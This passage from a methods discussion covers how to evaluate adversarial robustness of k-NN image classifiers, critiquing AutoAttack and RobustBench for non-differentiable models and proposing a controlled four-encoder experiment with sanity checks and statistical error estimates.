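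A comparison should plot accuracy under random changes separately from accuracy under attack. If one in a thousand of the allowed changes to an image makes the classifier mislabel it, the classifier is right for 99.9% of random changes but always wrong against an attacker who can find such a change.

### Standards written for neural networks

The accepted rules for testing a defence mostly concern the attacker. Carlini and colleagues ask defenders to begin with a threat model, which sets out the attacker's goals, knowledge and abilities, because nobody can disprove a claim of robustness without one. They also require adaptive attacks, and consider a test without them to be of very little use. An attack outside the threat model can be informative, but doesn't refute the claim. So Hagai and Weiss's L2 attacks show how narrow the L-infinity robustness of the 69 leaderboard networks is, but don't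 refute it.

A defender may keep a small secret even from a white-box attacker, as cryptographers do with keys, if the secret is easy to replace and nobody can extract it by querying the system. The stored examples of a k-NN classifier hardly qualify, because replacing them means collecting and labelling a new data set. The test should therefore give the attacker access to them.

Tramèr and colleagues began each attack by reading the defence's paper for reasons it might fail. They argue that a convincing claim for a defence needs a strong adaptive test, but not that the techniques they broke are worthless. Separation losses need the same kind of test, and a failed evaluation leaves their benefit unproven but doesn't rule it out.

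Adaptive attacks take time and skill, and two teams may do them differently. AutoAttack is the usual compromise. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes its popularity to its lack of settings to adjust, its automatic convergence checks and its mix of attacks. Croce and colleagues use it to score the L-infinity and L2 entries on RobustBench, with fixed budgets for each data set. They run it independently of the defence's inventors and list a lower score if someone finds a better attack.

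RobustBench accepts only classifiers that generally have non-zero gradients, no randomness and no optimisation loop at prediction time. k-NN fails the first condition. Three of AutoAttack's four attacks follow gradients, so they would find almost no adversarial examples against 1-NN. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes and keeps those that lower the correct class's score. But 1-NN gives each class a score of either 0 or 1, so the score can't guide the search until the label changes. Running AutoAttack on 1-NN would therefore give a high robust accuracy even if 1-NN were not robust.

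AutoAttack has a warning that might catch the mistake. Square Attack is normally weaker than the gradient attacks, so if it lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after they have finished, AutoAttack warns that the result may be unreliable. Croce and colleagues added this warning after testing a network with a published robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack reduced that accuracy to 18.5%, and restarting Square Attack 30 times reduced it to 7.4%. But the warning does not appear if Square Attack fails as well.

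For 1-NN on pixels, the exact attack is better than any attack on the leaderboard. For k-NN on an encoder's features, the best available substitute is to attack a smooth approximation of the vote. This requires adapting the attack to the defence, which AutoAttack was meant to make unnecessary. A leaderboard for these classifiers would need its own standard attack.

Another limitation of RobustBench is that it ranks only robust models, so it doesn't show how much clean accuracy they lost. *VanillaBench* (2026) adds ordinary networks for comparison and finds that the newest robust models are closer to them than early ones were, but still substantially behind, particularly on CIFAR-100. A table of k-NN defences needs to include undefended k-NN for the same reason.

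Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that evaluation is getting harder across the field. They write that robustness to small, bounded changes remains largely unsolved after a decade, and that many tests of it still lack rigour. Research has moved to large language models, where nobody can formally define a harmful answer, attackers may type anything, and companies update their models without notice. The paper also discusses a possible reply, that researchers are at last working on real security problems.

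Most of those new difficulties don't affect k-NN on images, because misclassifications are easy to identify, the budget limits the attack, and anyone can keep a fixed copy of the stored data. 1-NN on pixels is also one of the few cases in which the exact answer can be computed. Rando and colleagues recommend such well-defined problems for scientific work because researchers can measure progress on them. The disagreements over k-NN defences come from avoidable differences in method and one real obstacle, the encoder.

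### A four-way test

A fair experiment would keep everything fixed except the encoder's training.

| | Trained on ordinary images | Trained on attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | A: plain | C: adversarial training |
| Cross-entropy and a separation loss | B: separation | D: both |

If each letter stands for the robust accuracy of k-NN on that encoder at a given budget, then B − A is the effect of separation alone, C − A is the effect of adversarial training alone, and D − C is the effect of adding separation to adversarial training. Comparing B with C shows which defence gives higher robust accuracy on its own, a question most papers leave open.

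Pang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results have this form, though not for k-NN. At 8/255, separation added 21 points on its own but only one point on top of untargeted adversarial training. A paper that reported only A and B would have given a very different impression of the loss from one that reported only C and D. Both gains are uncertain because the attack missed some adversarial examples.

All four encoders should have the same architecture, such as an 18-layer residual network, and the same training images, with no extra data. C and D should be trained against the same attack. In D, the separation loss should act on the attacked images, since that is where the classes overlap. Each method should get the same number of trial settings, and the best should be chosen by k-NN's accuracy on attacked validation images. Adversarial training will still use several times as much computing, so the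 paper should report how much each method used. Several runs from different random starting weights would show how much the results vary by chance.

In a fair comparison, the k-NN classifier takes its features from the same layer of each encoder and stores the same unaltered images. Pruning or augmenting them would introduce another defence, so that belongs in a separate experiment. Both k = 1 and a larger value, chosen in advance, are worth testing. The encoders' features may differ in overall scale, which doesn't affect k-NN.

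Every attack must change the pixels. A reasonable set would include:

- gradient attacks on a smooth version of the neighbours' vote, with several choices of guide images and many restarts
- attacks on the network's own output, to see whether the results also fool k-NN
- straight-line moves towards stored images of other classes
- a search that uses only the predicted labels

An image counts as robust only if every attack fails on it, as in AutoAttack. The experimenters should put as much effort into breaking D as into breaking A, and publish the encoders and stored data so that others can try.

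The results would be curves for L2 and L-infinity, starting at clean accuracy and continuing until accuracy is close to zero. A few checks take almost no extra work. No curve must rise as the budget grows. Accuracy at an L2 budget of ε√m must not exceed accuracy at an L-infinity budget of ε on the same images, which is the check that Hagai and Weiss's MNIST figures fail. If accuracy doesn't reach zero at a large enough budget, the attack is broken, because an attacker can replace the picture with a stored one from another class.

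With 1,000 test images and an accuracy near 50%, the standard error is about 1.6 points, so a difference of one or two points between encoders would be weak evidence that one is better. With 10,000 images, the standard error falls to 0.5 points. Testing all four encoders on the same images makes the comparison more precise, because the experimenters can count the images on which two encoders differ. The same plot should include exact 1-NN on raw pixels as a reference that a stronger attack cannot lower. If the curves for B and C cross, reporting the budget at which they cross is more useful than naming a single winner.
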